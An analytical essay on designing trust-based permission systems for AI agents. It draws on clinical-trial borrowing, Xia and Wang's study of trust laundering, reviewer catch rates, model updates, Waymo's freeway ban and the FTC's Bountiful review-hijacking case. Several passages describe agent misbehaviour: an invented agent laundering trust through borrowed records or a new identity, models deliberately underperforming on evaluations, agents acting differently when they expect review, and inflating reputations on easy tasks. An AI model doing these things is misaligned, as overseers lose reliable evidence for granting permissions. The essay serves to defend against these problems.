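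Their pooled method estimates how success rates vary across all the tasks in a benchmark and uses that to predict results over many attempts. They tested it on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task to check against. When predicting results over sixty attempts from only five trials per task, the direct method was off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and the pooled method by 1.4 to 6.6. Once there were as many trials as attempts to predict, an unbiased direct count was more accurate, so pooling is mainly useful early on. These errors are also for averages over a benchmark, while an operator needs to know about one category, which may differ from the others.

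When cancer researchers test a drug on several types of tumour that share a mutation, one type may respond differently from the rest. Vemurafenib produced a response in 42% of patients with one kind of lung cancer but in almost none with colorectal cancer. In *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of four tumour types with 30 patients each. In one scenario, the drug raised the response rate from 15% to 30% for three types and did nothing for the fourth. They set the pass mark so that each type would pass about 5% of the time if the drug worked for none.

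| Borrowing between tumour types | Chance of passing where the drug works | Chance of passing where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5% |
| Weak | about 72% | 6.8% |
| Strong | about 89% | 50.5% |

Strong borrowing made the drug look effective for the fourth type half the time. It also made the estimate for that type about as inaccurate as if there had been no borrowing and only half the patients. Borrowing from an agent's routine categories could easily distort the estimate for project scoping in the same way.

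### A formula for borrowing between skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied borrowing for AI agents, and also how an agent could exploit it. They consider a platform that sends each task to whichever agent it trusts most for the skill involved. The platform estimates its trust in agent i for skill k as

trust(i, k) = Σ W(k, k′) × n(i, k′) × o(i, k′) ÷ Σ W(k, k′) × n(i, k′)

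Both sums run over every skill k′, including k itself. Here n(i, k′) is the number of times the agent has attempted skill k′, and o(i, k′) is its average score on those attempts, from 0 to 1. The weight W(k, k′) determines how much an attempt at skill k′ counts when the platform judges skill k. An attempt at k itself has a weight of 1. The result is a weighted average of the agent's scores, in which frequently attempted skills count for more.

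The methods that Xia and Wang compare differ only in the weights they give to other skills.

| Method | Weight on other skills | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0 | The agent's score on skill k alone |
| Full pooling | 1 | One overall score, used for every skill |
| Fixed borrowing | β for skills in the same group, 0 for the rest | Mostly skill k, with some help from related skills |
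| Learned borrowing | β times the correlation between the two skills, or 0 if that is negative | As above, but the data decide which skills are related |

The correlation in the last row describes whether agents that do well at one skill also tend to do well at the other.

Even a small weight on outcomes from another category can change an estimate substantially. Schachter's agent had 2 successes in 3 attempts at project scoping, and 84 in 91 at support triage. If triage outcomes count toward scoping at a weight of 0.1, the estimated success rate for scoping is (2 + 8.4) ÷ (3 + 9.1), or 0.86, up from 0.67 on scoping outcomes alone. Triage supplies three-quarters of the evidence because it has thirty times as many outcomes. Adding the same weighted outcomes to Schachter's Beta distribution gives Beta(11.4, 2.7), with trust of 0.81 and uncertainty of 0.14. That moves project scoping from Draft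 to Soft-Execute, even though the agent hasn't scoped another project.

### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang score each method by its *regret*, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the chosen one, averaged over the skills. They simulated 12 agents with four skills in two groups and ran 500 trials for each combination of settings.

Borrowing evidence across skills helped most when the agents differed widely, the evidence per skill was sparse and the skills were correlated. With very different agents and one attempt per skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without. The results of the two methods converged as attempts accumulated. When the agents were similar, a single overall score worked well enough. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made results worse, and it worked best to learn the correlations from the data and borrow only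 where they were positive.

A weight of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit. Higher weights reduced regret very little further but gave unqualified agents more chances to win tasks.

To see whether real agents differ enough for this to matter, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The results covered 14 agents, each tested on the same 168 tasks, and Xia and Wang treated the main app in each task as the skill. The best agent differed between phone, payment and music tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for using the best overall agent for every task.

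This is weaker evidence for borrowing than it might seem, because it compares separate scores with one overall score, and neither involves partial borrowing. The agents had also made about 24 attempts per app, which left little for borrowing to improve. The reduction in regret from 0.176 to 0.107 comes entirely from simulation.

The gain of 0.041 may also be partly luck, because the same scores were used to pick the best agent for each app and to measure how good that choice was, so the result could hardly have been negative. When Xia and Wang divided the tasks by difficulty, the gain rose to between 0.059 and 0.089, and on a separate set of 380 harder tasks it fell to 0.010. They attribute this to correlation, since the gain was smaller where the skills were more correlated. But the gain was also smaller where there were more attempts per app, as would be expected if luck contributed to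 it. It was largest with 9 to 12 attempts per app, smaller with 24, and smallest with nearly 48.

### How borrowing launders trust

The formula has a serious flaw when an agent has never attempted the skill in question. Suppose it has attempted just one other skill, B times, with an average score of o, and the weight between the two skills is β. Its estimated trust for the new skill is

(β × B × o) ÷ (β × B) = o

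When the only evidence comes from another category, the weight and the number of attempts both cancel. An agent with one perfect result in note-taking and no record of making phone calls gets a perfect score for phone calls, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. The designer chose a low weight so that note-taking would count for little, but there is no direct evidence to outweigh it.

Xia and Wang tested this on the AppWorld results by adding an invented agent with a perfect record in the note-taking app and no attempts at phone tasks. The platform chose it for the phone tasks, which it couldn't do, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. This is trust laundering through borrowing, and it had the same result when an agent returned under a new identity to shed a bad record.

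The invented agent also distorted the measure of whether separate scores were worthwhile. For this pair of skills, the gain from separate scores was 0.19 using only the honest records. Including the invented agent changed the apparent gain to −0.06, because its perfect note-taking record made it look like the best agent overall. An auditor relying on that figure might have recommended a single score for everything, which would have made the problem worse.

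Several plausible defences failed. Limiting how much evidence an agent may build up in other skills failed because the number of attempts cancels out of the formula, so a single attempt is enough to get around the limit. Capping the borrowed contribution also failed, because when an agent has no other evidence, the borrowed evidence is all that counts, however small the cap.

Learned correlations were the safest option in the honest simulations, but they didn't help against this agent. Note-taking and phone tasks had a correlation of 0.86 among the real agents, so the method correctly treated the two skills as related and allowed borrowing between them. The correlation describes agents in general, so only attempts at phone tasks could show that this agent was an exception. Xia and Wang also tried a detector that looked for agents with a perfect record in one skill and none in the other. It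 found every such agent with no false alarms, but regret stayed at 0.94 because nothing happened to the agents it flagged.

The defence that worked was to refuse any borrowing for an agent with no direct evidence in the skill. It brought regret from the invented agent back to 0 and did not affect the honest gain of 0.19. Although the rule does not end the problem, it limits it because it depends on whether direct evidence exists, which neither a good record elsewhere nor a change of weight can alter.

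Such a rule has fewer drawbacks in a permission system than on a platform like Xia and Wang's. A platform that trusts newcomers only after they have attempted a skill must find a way to give them a first attempt, which may go badly for a customer. An agent in Draft can collect direct evidence while a person checks each piece of work.

Xia and Wang's study differs from a permission system in other ways. Its agents compete to be chosen, so an unqualified agent has to outscore every rival. An agent seeking a permission only has to reach a fixed threshold, which may be easier. But Schachter's system also limits uncertainty, which Xia and Wang's formula doesn't do. A program could check every outcome in AppWorld, whereas many outcomes in Schachter's log depend on what a user thought of a draft. The agents ran on models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer agents may differ from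 one another by more or less. Xia and Wang also constructed the attackers themselves, so the results don't show how often anyone tries this in practice. The cancellation follows from simple algebra, though, so it will happen in any system that uses the formula without further safeguards.

### Limiting how much a category borrows

The cancellation happens because the formula has no starting distribution. One method that Chen and colleagues consider for cancer trials uses the same kind of weighted evidence but adds it to a starting Beta distribution, as Schachter's system does for direct evidence. If that distribution is flat, Beta(1, 1), one success in another category at a weight of 0.1 gives an untried category Beta(1.1, 1). Trust is then 0.52 and uncertainty is 0.95, so the agent stays in Draft. The weight and the amount of evidence now both affect the result, so a cap on either has some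 effect.

A Beta distribution doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an agent can make up for a low weight with many runs. At a weight of 0.1, 120 clean runs in another category count as 12. Under Schachter's thresholds, that is enough for an agent to reach Auto-Execute for an action it has never attempted.

Chen and colleagues describe a convention that deals with this: the evidence borrowed for a tumour type shouldn't exceed the evidence from that type's own patients. They allow that rare cancers may justify slightly more. Under this convention, an agent with no direct record in a category can't borrow any evidence, so Xia and Wang's rule is a special case. The convention also limits borrowing after the first few attempts, when Xia and Wang's rule no longer applies. Project scoping has three outcomes of its own, so it could borrow the equivalent of three from triage instead of nine.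 Its trust would then be 0.72 and its uncertainty 0.25, and the agent would stay in Draft.

Another safeguard is to let borrowed evidence affect trust but never reduce uncertainty. An agent with a strong record in other categories would then start with a higher trust score, but it would still need twelve direct outcomes before its uncertainty was low enough for Auto-Execute. This is an inference from how trust and uncertainty work, and Schachter hasn't tried it.

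Operators can also abuse the choice of which categories to borrow from. Borrowing from triage at a weight of 0.1 raised project scoping to Soft-Execute, but borrowing from publisher emails at the same weight would give trust of 0.62 and leave it in Draft. Publisher emails are arguably the better comparison, since they and project scoping both involve judgement about a particular piece of business, but an operator who wanted project scoping promoted would prefer triage.

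Drug regulators have to guard against the same temptation. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company that wants to borrow evidence should specify in advance its method and its rules for choosing sources, explain why each source is relevant, and document the steps it took to avoid picking only the favourable ones. The operator of a permission system could likewise write down each weight and the reason for it before looking at the log, and include the categories where the agent has done badly.

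Under the guideline's test, groups are similar enough to pool in the ordinary way if nobody has grounds, before seeing the results, to expect a better outcome in one than in another. If a drug targets a particular molecule, patients whose tumours carry the molecule should respond better than patients whose tumours don't, so the two groups fail the test. Triage and project scoping fail it too, because anyone would expect an agent to find scoping harder. Two kinds of support ticket might pass.

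Companies should also plan for new data that may conflict with the borrowed evidence. For an agent, that would mean comparing its direct record in a category with the record it borrows from, and reducing the weight of the borrowed record if the two diverge. This check has little power early on. An agent that succeeded at scoping as often as it does at triage, 92% of the time, would still have a 21% chance of at least one failure in three attempts. Its actual scoping record of two successes and one failure is therefore too little evidence to conclude that the categories differ, and a cap has to protect the category until there is more.

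For serious actions, a designer could instead start from a pessimistic assumption. When closely related drugs have failed, the FDA describes one option as using "skeptical priors", starting distributions that make a large benefit harder to establish. A category that started at Beta(1, 5), as though the agent had already failed four times, would need 28 clean runs for Auto-Execute instead of 12. Borrowing evidence from other categories could then offset part of that handicap.

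Evidence can also come from what an agent is doing now, as well as from its past results. In MiniRep, the debating agents' votes depend on both their history and a check of the answer they have just given, because an agent can build a good reputation honestly and then misuse it. When an attacker controlled some of the agents, MiniRep answered an average of 62% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54% for the best other method Zhang and colleagues tried. A permission system could similarly check each action before it runs, so that a good record, whether direct or borrowed, wouldn't be enough to get a plainly bad action approved.

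If borrowed evidence cannot exceed direct evidence, borrowing can at best halve the number of runs a category needs. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 150 clean runs in each category instead of 299, and 3,000 across twenty categories instead of 5,980. The 150 direct runs on their own rule out only failure rates above 2%. Lowering that limit to 1% depends on the designer being right that the categories fail at similar rates.

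## Checking that the record was earned under the same conditions

When a category borrows evidence, the designer knows that it comes from somewhere else. An agent's direct record can mislead in the same way without anyone noticing, because actions with the same name can happen under different conditions. Schachter's system counts an email as a "publisher email" whether or not a person reads it before it goes out, and whether last year's model or this year's wrote it. If these conditions affect how often the agent fails, the actions belong to different reference classes, and the old outcomes are borrowed evidence that the system counts at full weight.

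### Reviewed drafts and unreviewed actions

Almost every promotion has this problem. The agent earns its record while a person reviews its drafts, and the record then permits it to act without review. What the log measures is how often the reviewer objected, which depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If a share e of the drafts contain a mistake, and the reviewer catches a share c of those mistakes, then

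logged failure rate = e × c

Suppose 5% of an agent's drafts contain a mistake. If a careful reviewer catches 90% of them, the logged failure rate is 4.5%, and only 0.5% of drafts go out with a mistake. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only 20%, the logged rate falls to 1%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before and 4% of its drafts now go out with one. An operator who promoted the agent at this point would be mistaking the reviewer's inattention for an improvement in the agent.

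Weber and Taneja admit that their own promotion rule, which relies partly on a low correction rate, has this weakness. They recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and running periodic "seeded checks", but don't describe how to run one. The obvious way is to add drafts with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 12 out of 20, c is about 0.6, so a logged failure rate of 3% suggests a true rate of 5%. But 20 drafts is a small sample, so the reviewer's real catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the agent's true failure rate between 3.7% and 8.3%. Measuring the catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred seeded drafts.

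Drafts with planted mistakes take up reviewers' time, and the system has to stop any that reviewers approve from going out. The mistakes must also resemble the agent's real ones, since glaring errors would make reviewers look more careful than they are.

Some signs of careless review are already in the logs. A reviewer who approves a long email after two seconds hasn't read it. If corrections fall for several unrelated agents in the same week, the most likely explanation is a change in the reviewer. Complaints from recipients are useful too, because they should fall along with corrections if the agent is really improving.

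Even attentive people approve things they shouldn't. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share and found that they often allowed too much or too little. A model built from their answers predicted people's decisions with 85% accuracy. But the model predicts what a user will approve, not what will turn out well, and a track record made of approvals has the same limitation.

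### What edits reveal

Schachter's system gives less credit the more a user edits a draft. It measures edits by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The table below, calculated from his weights and thresholds, shows what would happen to a new agent if users changed every draft by a similar amount.

| Text changed in every draft | Effect of each draft | Result |
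|---|---|---|
| None | adds 1 to α | Auto-Execute after 12 drafts |
| 1–15% | adds 0.7 to α | Auto-Execute after 17 drafts |
| 16–40% | adds 0.3 to α | Auto-Execute after 38 drafts |
| 41–70% | no change | Stays in Draft |
| Over 70% | adds 0.5 to β | Restricted after 7 drafts |

In the third row, an agent whose user rewrites a third of every email still reaches Auto-Execute, only more slowly, because edits of that size never add to β. Its trust score at that point is 0.93, the same as for an agent whose user never edits its drafts. This is a problem because Schachter calls edits in this range "significant rework" and presumably doesn't want such an agent sending emails on its own.

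One fix is to add the missing credit to β, so that a draft with a third of its text changed adds 0.3 to α and 0.7 to β. The agent's trust score would then settle near 0.3. But an agent whose drafts always need small edits would settle near 0.7 and never leave Draft, even if the user was only adjusting the tone.

The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a price from $1,000 to $10,000 adds one character, or 0.2% of a 500-character email, and the agent gets 0.7 of a success for a mistake that could have cost the studio $9,000. A system could count any change to an amount, date, name or recipient as a failure, but someone would have to write rules to detect those changes.

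### Evidence after promotion

Once an agent acts alone, there are no drafts to edit, so the best source of evidence disappears. Schachter doesn't explain what counts as a success at this stage. If a system counted every action that drew no complaint as a success, the record would grow even if nobody had checked them. It is safer to log supervised and unsupervised outcomes separately and have a person check a random sample of the unsupervised ones. If one in ten is checked, it would take nearly 3,000 unsupervised actions to get the 299 clean checks that rule out a failure rate above 1%.

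An agent may also behave differently when it expects a review. It might leave a gap for the user to fill in, which is harmless in a draft but not in an email sent without review. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent models often suspect they are being tested. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, cites experiments in which models deliberately did worse on an evaluation. Those experiments took place in controlled settings and don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary office work.

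A designer can reduce the difference by having the agent issue the same command whether or not a person will review it, and deciding only afterwards which commands to hold for review. This adds little work beyond the reviews themselves. An agent might still guess from the time of day or the size of a payment that someone is likely to look, so the solution is incomplete.

### Records from an older model

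An agent can keep its name and record while the language model behind it changes. Schachter credits his decay rule with taking Auto-Execute away from an agent within two weeks of a model update. But the rule covers only idle categories. Even if it had applied to that agent's emails, the trust score would not have changed, because multiplying α and β by the same 0.95 preserves their ratio. His example of a seasoned publisher record has trust of 0.91 and uncertainty of 0.04, or roughly Beta(45.5, 4.5). Two full weeks of decay would raise its uncertainty only to about 0.08, well within the limit for Auto-Execute.

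Two or three dismissals would have been enough, because each adds 2 to β and the trust score only has to fall below 0.85. The agent in that example wrote about three replies a week, so two or three bad ones in two weeks is plausible. But the user must have been reading the replies, either after they went out or because the second gate had held them back, since decay wouldn't have helped someone who had stopped reading them.

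Applying the decay to busy categories too would make recent outcomes count for more. With a daily factor of 0.95, a record levels off at about twenty days' worth of outcomes. That is plenty for a support desk that handles ten tickets a day. But publisher replies arrive at about 0.44 a day, so their record would level off at about nine outcomes. Its uncertainty would stay near 0.2, so the agent could never reach Auto-Execute, even if every reply was perfect.

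Schachter's second safeguard automatically raises uncertainty whenever the underlying model changes, though he doesn't specify by how much. The strictest version would reset the record to Beta(1, 1) at every update, since the old outcomes belong to a different model. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports a similar argument from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Reimer points out that the software and vehicles at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keep changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles.

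The argument against a full reset is that it discards too much evidence. An agent that writes 40 publisher replies a quarter and gets a new model every quarter could never complete 299 clean runs on one version. Waymo similarly combines all its software releases in its published crash statistics, because dividing the miles into smaller groups would make real differences harder to detect. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown.

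However, Waymo decides whether a new release is safe by testing it against a separate set of acceptance criteria before putting it on the road. It doesn't base that decision on the combined statistics, which show how its cars have compared with human drivers so far.

An operator could do the same by rerunning a fixed set of past tasks on the new model before it takes over. This takes computing time and some effort to keep the tasks up to date, and it covers only situations that have already come up. Old outcomes could then count as borrowed evidence, which by convention never exceeds direct evidence. After an update the agent would return to Draft and need six clean runs instead of twelve to regain Auto-Execute.

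The logs can show the effect of an update only if the system stores the model version with every outcome. Even then, small declines are hard to spot. If an update doubles an agent's failure rate from 5% to 10%, there is still a 12% chance that its next twenty runs are all clean. The system should treat changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory the same way. Schachter's agents remember the corrections users have made, so an agent that lost its memory would keep a trust score it had earned using knowledge it no longer has.

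A drop after an update can have causes other than the model. Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes. If the agent has got worse, they recommend going back to the earlier version and reviewing more of the agent's work. If its supervisor now works differently, the agent needs new examples to learn from. If the standard for judging its work has changed, someone has to re-score the old outcomes before comparing them with the new ones.

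### Records built on easy tasks

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They are describing open markets, where agents choose their work, but the same thing can happen in a company even if the agent doesn't choose its tasks. Users may give it routine emails and write the delicate ones themselves. The agent may also pass difficult cases to a person, which is sensible but keeps those cases out of its record.

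Suppose an agent gets 98% of easy tickets right and 60% of hard ones. If 95 of the 100 tickets in its record were easy, its success rate is about 96%. If it is then allowed to handle all tickets, and half of them are hard, the rate falls to 79%. The agent is as capable as before, and every outcome in its record was logged accurately.

Some safety measures make this more likely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting the value of transactions for agents that have earned little trust, and loosening the limits as trust grows. This is sensible, but an agent then earns its first promotion entirely on small transactions. An operator should therefore raise the limit in steps, and count mainly the outcomes near the current limit when deciding whether to raise it again. That slows promotion, since transactions near the limit are usually the rarest.

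Schachter's system has a related gap. It lowers the stakes for recurring patterns, such as one vendor's monthly invoice, but his description doesn't exclude approvals of those invoices from the record for all expense reports. His sample record for expense reports has 47 successes and one failure. If 40 of the successes came from recurring invoices, the record for other expense reports would be seven successes and one failure, or Beta(8, 2). Trust would be 0.80 and uncertainty 0.20, which would permit Soft-Execute but not the Auto-Execute that the full record permits.

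His adjustment for payment size doesn't solve this problem. It compares the amount with the category's median but at most doubles the stakes. If the median expense is $50, a $10,000 invoice gets the same factor as a $100 one.

An auditor can look for this problem in the logs by comparing the tasks in the record with the tasks the permission would cover, including those that people kept for themselves or that the agent passed on. If nearly all the successes are on small, repetitive tasks, the record supports a permission only for that kind of work.

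A designer can also correct the success rate for the difference in mix:

expected success rate = Σ (share of future tasks at each difficulty × success rate at that difficulty)

In the ticket example, this gives 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.79. Waymo makes a similar correction when it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Crash rates vary across a city, so it weights the human rates by how much its own cars drive in each area.

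The correction requires someone other than the agent to rate each task's difficulty before the outcome is known, or failures will tend to get the label "hard" afterwards. The result also depends heavily on the few hard tasks in the record. The agent in the example attempted five and got three right, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The only way to narrow that range is to give the agent more hard tasks while a person checks its work. Choosing those tasks at random from everything that comes in prevents both the agent and its operator from picking favourable ones, though reviewers will then spend time on drafts that are no use to them.

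Penalising an agent for passing on difficult tasks would be a mistake, because it would encourage the agent to guess when it should ask. It is enough to report how often the agent passes on tasks alongside its success rate.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The same cars, running the same software, were still allowed to carry passengers on city streets, where Sataua reports that they provide more than half a million rides a week.

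Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the incidents behind the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars' repeated entry into construction zones made driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

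In September, Waymo called its crash data "unequivocal". The data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives crashes per million miles for each area.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
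| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These figures provide very little evidence about freeway driving. Waymo says the human rates exclude freeways and it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. The data also leave out Miami, one of the places where it offered freeway rides. The statistics count only crashes, so they omit a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything. The DMV's objection and Waymo's 82% can therefore both be correct.

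The choice of what to count also affects the city figures. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury-causing crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so neither refutes the other, but someone deciding whether to allow the cars in Austin could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they read.

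Sataua notes that Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It didn't rely on its city record alone, so this isn't a case of trust laundering. But it would be a mistake for someone else to read the 82% as evidence about freeways.

The DMV treated freeways as a separate category and withdrew only the permission that the evidence concerned. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo treated a failure on Californian freeways as evidence about freeways in Texas, Arizona and Florida, but not about city streets. A permission system could likewise apply failures to related settings more readily than successes, since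 wrongly extending a failure leads to extra review rather than an unsupervised mistake.

For an AI agent, a new setting might be another country's customers, a different accounting system or an unfamiliar subject. The effect of the change can be hard to see in an average score. In a pilot by Weber and Taneja, requests moved to a new topic, and the agent's average quality score, as judged by another model, was still 0.930 out of 1, but its score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770. Switching to a different method of generating answers raised the next-step score to 0.905. The pilot used only 40 to 60 requests per test, and Weber and Taneja offer it as an illustration.

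The log needs a few fields that describe the setting of each action, such as the customer's country or the system involved. When an action's setting is rare in the record, the agent should return to Draft. The log should also include near misses, such as actions that a user cancelled at the last moment or that another control blocked. Separating the record by setting leads to more approvals and leaves less evidence for each setting, so it makes sense to track only settings that are likely to change why the agent fails.

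Regaining a permission should also require evidence from the setting where the agent failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the November incidents followed similar ones on May 18, after which the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo made corrections. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and within four months its cars were entering construction zones again. Thousands of incident-free miles on open freeway would have been weak evidence that the corrections worked, because the fault appeared only at construction zones.

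## Merging categories to inherit a good record

A record can also become misleading when an operator merges two categories, even if the agent's working conditions stay the same. The merge takes a minute and adds nothing to the log.

### Dilution and inheritance

Merging categories can help an agent gain a permission in two ways. In *dilution*, the agent's failures at one kind of action become a smaller share of a larger total. In *inheritance*, an action the agent has never performed takes on the record of actions the agent has performed.

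In Schachter's sample records, the agent has seven successes and three failures at publisher emails, so those emails stay in Draft. If the studio merged them with support triage as "external communications", the combined record would be Beta(92, 11), with trust of 0.89 and uncertainty of 0.02, and the agent could write to publishers without approval. The log would still contain all three failures, but they would be diluted among 101 outcomes instead of 10. The trust score for triage would fall only from 0.91 to 0.89, so the operator would lose very little by merging the categories.

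A new action can inherit a good record even when there are no failures to hide. Suppose the studio counts refund offers as part of support triage. The agent has never offered a refund, so the log doesn't change and trust stays at 0.91. The agent can then make its first refund offer without approval, whereas a separate category would have required twelve clean drafts first.

An inherited record also protects the new action once it starts going wrong. Each dismissal adds 2 to β. If refund offers had their own category, two dismissals in a row would give Beta(1, 5), and the agent would drop to Restricted. Within support triage, three in a row would leave trust at 0.86, still enough for Auto-Execute. A fourth would lower it to 0.84, and the agent would lose Auto-Execute for triage too, even though its ticket routing had not gotten worse.

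Even that may not happen if tickets keep arriving between the refunds. Over a long log, a category stays in Auto-Execute if dismissals make up no more than about 8% of its outcomes. An action that accounts for 8% of a category could therefore fail every time and the category would stay in Auto-Execute, provided the agent did everything else perfectly.

An auditor can find dilution by sorting the log into narrower categories, because the log still contains the failures. Inheritance is harder to spot because a new action has no outcomes to sort. The main sign is that every outcome used to justify the permission came before the action joined the category, and an auditor can see this only if the system records when each action joined.

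The best evidence of how people use mergers comes from markets where a good record brings in money.

### The Bountiful case

In February 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over "review hijacking", in which a seller takes or reuses another product's reviews. The defendant, The Bountiful Company, makes vitamins and supplements under brands such as Nature's Bounty and sells them to Amazon, which resells them to the public.

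Amazon lets vendors create, or ask it to create, a "variation relationship" between products that differ only in narrow ways, such as colour, size, quantity or flavour. The products then share a page that shows their combined number of ratings, average rating and reviews. They also share any "#1 Best Seller" or "Amazon's Choice" badge.

According to the FTC's complaint, Bountiful used this feature in 2020 and 2021 to join supplements with different formulations. In March 2020, for example, it began selling two products called Stress Comfort and asked Amazon to combine them with three established ones. According to an internal message, certain launches "were NOT selling", and the company had merged them with other supplements to give their ratings "a little boost" and let them "borrow" the badges. Gizmodo reports that Bountiful's ecommerce development director wrote in August 2020 that people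 did not love the Stress Comfort products but that sales had "spiked the second we variated the pages", and suggested doing the same with other products.

Bountiful's mergers had both effects. The new supplements started with ratings they hadn't earned, and when customers disliked them, the bad reviews barely lowered the combined rating. Suppose an established product has 2,000 ratings averaging 4.6 stars and a new one has 20 averaging 3.0. After a merger, both show 4.58. The new product gains about 1.6 stars and the old one loses less than two hundredths of a star, so a company that owns both has little to lose. The badges added to the gain. As with a permission, a product either has a badge or doesn't, and the new supplements got theirs immediately.

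The emails are unusually direct evidence of motive, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings mattered. A shared page also shows a new product to people who came for a popular one, and some of the extra sales may have come from that exposure alone. Bountiful neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Natural Products Insider's *FTC approves $600,000 fine for Bountiful in ‘review hijacking’ case*. In a statement in Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company ‘Hijacked’ Amazon reviews to boost sales*, the company described the variations as a way to help people find similar products and said customers were "neither deceived nor harmed".

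The FTC (2023) approved a final order in March by four votes to none. The order required Bountiful to pay $600,000 for the benefit of consumers and barred it from using deceptive review tactics.

### Why the FTC dropped a general ban

The FTC also tried to write a general rule. In July 2023 it proposed to stop businesses from making reviews of one product appear to be about a "substantially different product", which it defined as one that differs "in one or more material attributes other than color, size, count, or flavor".

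Commenters disagreed about almost every part of the definition. Some wanted to remove flavour from the list of harmless differences, some wanted to add other attributes, and some wanted no list at all. Amazon and several trade associations were among those who proposed changes. Others asked how the definition would apply to an updated version of a product.

In January 2024 the FTC announced that it would not go ahead with this provision. It wrote in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), published that August, that it was "not able to resolve those concerns on the current rulemaking record". The final rule bans fake reviews and several other practices but doesn't cover the reuse of genuine ones. The FTC left open the possibility of returning to the subject, and it can presumably still treat a misleading merger as false advertising, as it did with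 Bountiful. It would then have to argue each case on its facts, usually without internal emails as useful as those in the Bountiful case.

The dispute over flavour shows the problem with a fixed list of harmless differences. Flavour hardly matters in a capsule that people swallow whole, but it may be what people care about most in a protein shake. A similar list for agents might include the recipient of an email, since an agent writes to different people every day. Changing the recipient from one colleague to another would be harmless, but changing it from a colleague to a journalist would not.

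*Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, treats reviews shared between two products as more likely to be lawful if the customer's experience would be materially the same with either product. Even two sizes of the same product can fail this test, for instance if the manufacturer makes one to a lower standard. The test also applies to a product that changes over time, and new reviews that comment on the change may be a sign that the old ones have become misleading.

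The British test requires more judgement than a list, and two honest people may apply it differently, but it addresses the right question. For an agent, the equivalent test would be whether the old record is still a good guide to how often the new action fails and how much harm a failure does.

The CMA has also put pressure on Amazon directly. In June 2025 it announced that the company had promised to detect and remove what the CMA calls "catalogue abuse", and to punish sellers who engage in it, banning them if necessary. The CMA gave the example of a shopper who finds a pair of five-star headphones and then discovers that most of the reviews are about a phone charger.

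### Amazon's 2026 policy

Until 2026, all the products in an Amazon variation shared their reviews, even if they differed significantly. In *Changes to review sharing across product variations starting Feb 12*, Amazon told sellers that products in a variation would share reviews only if they had "minor differences that don't affect functionality". It planned to introduce the change one product category at a time and finish by May 31.

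Products that differ only in colour or pack size can still share reviews, as can king-sized and queen-sized bedding. PPC Land's *Amazon's Seller Assistant now checks review sharing eligibility per variation* (2026) reports that cleaning sprays with different scents can share reviews, but perfumes and candles can't, because people buy them for their scent. A machine that makes two waffles can't share reviews with one that makes four.

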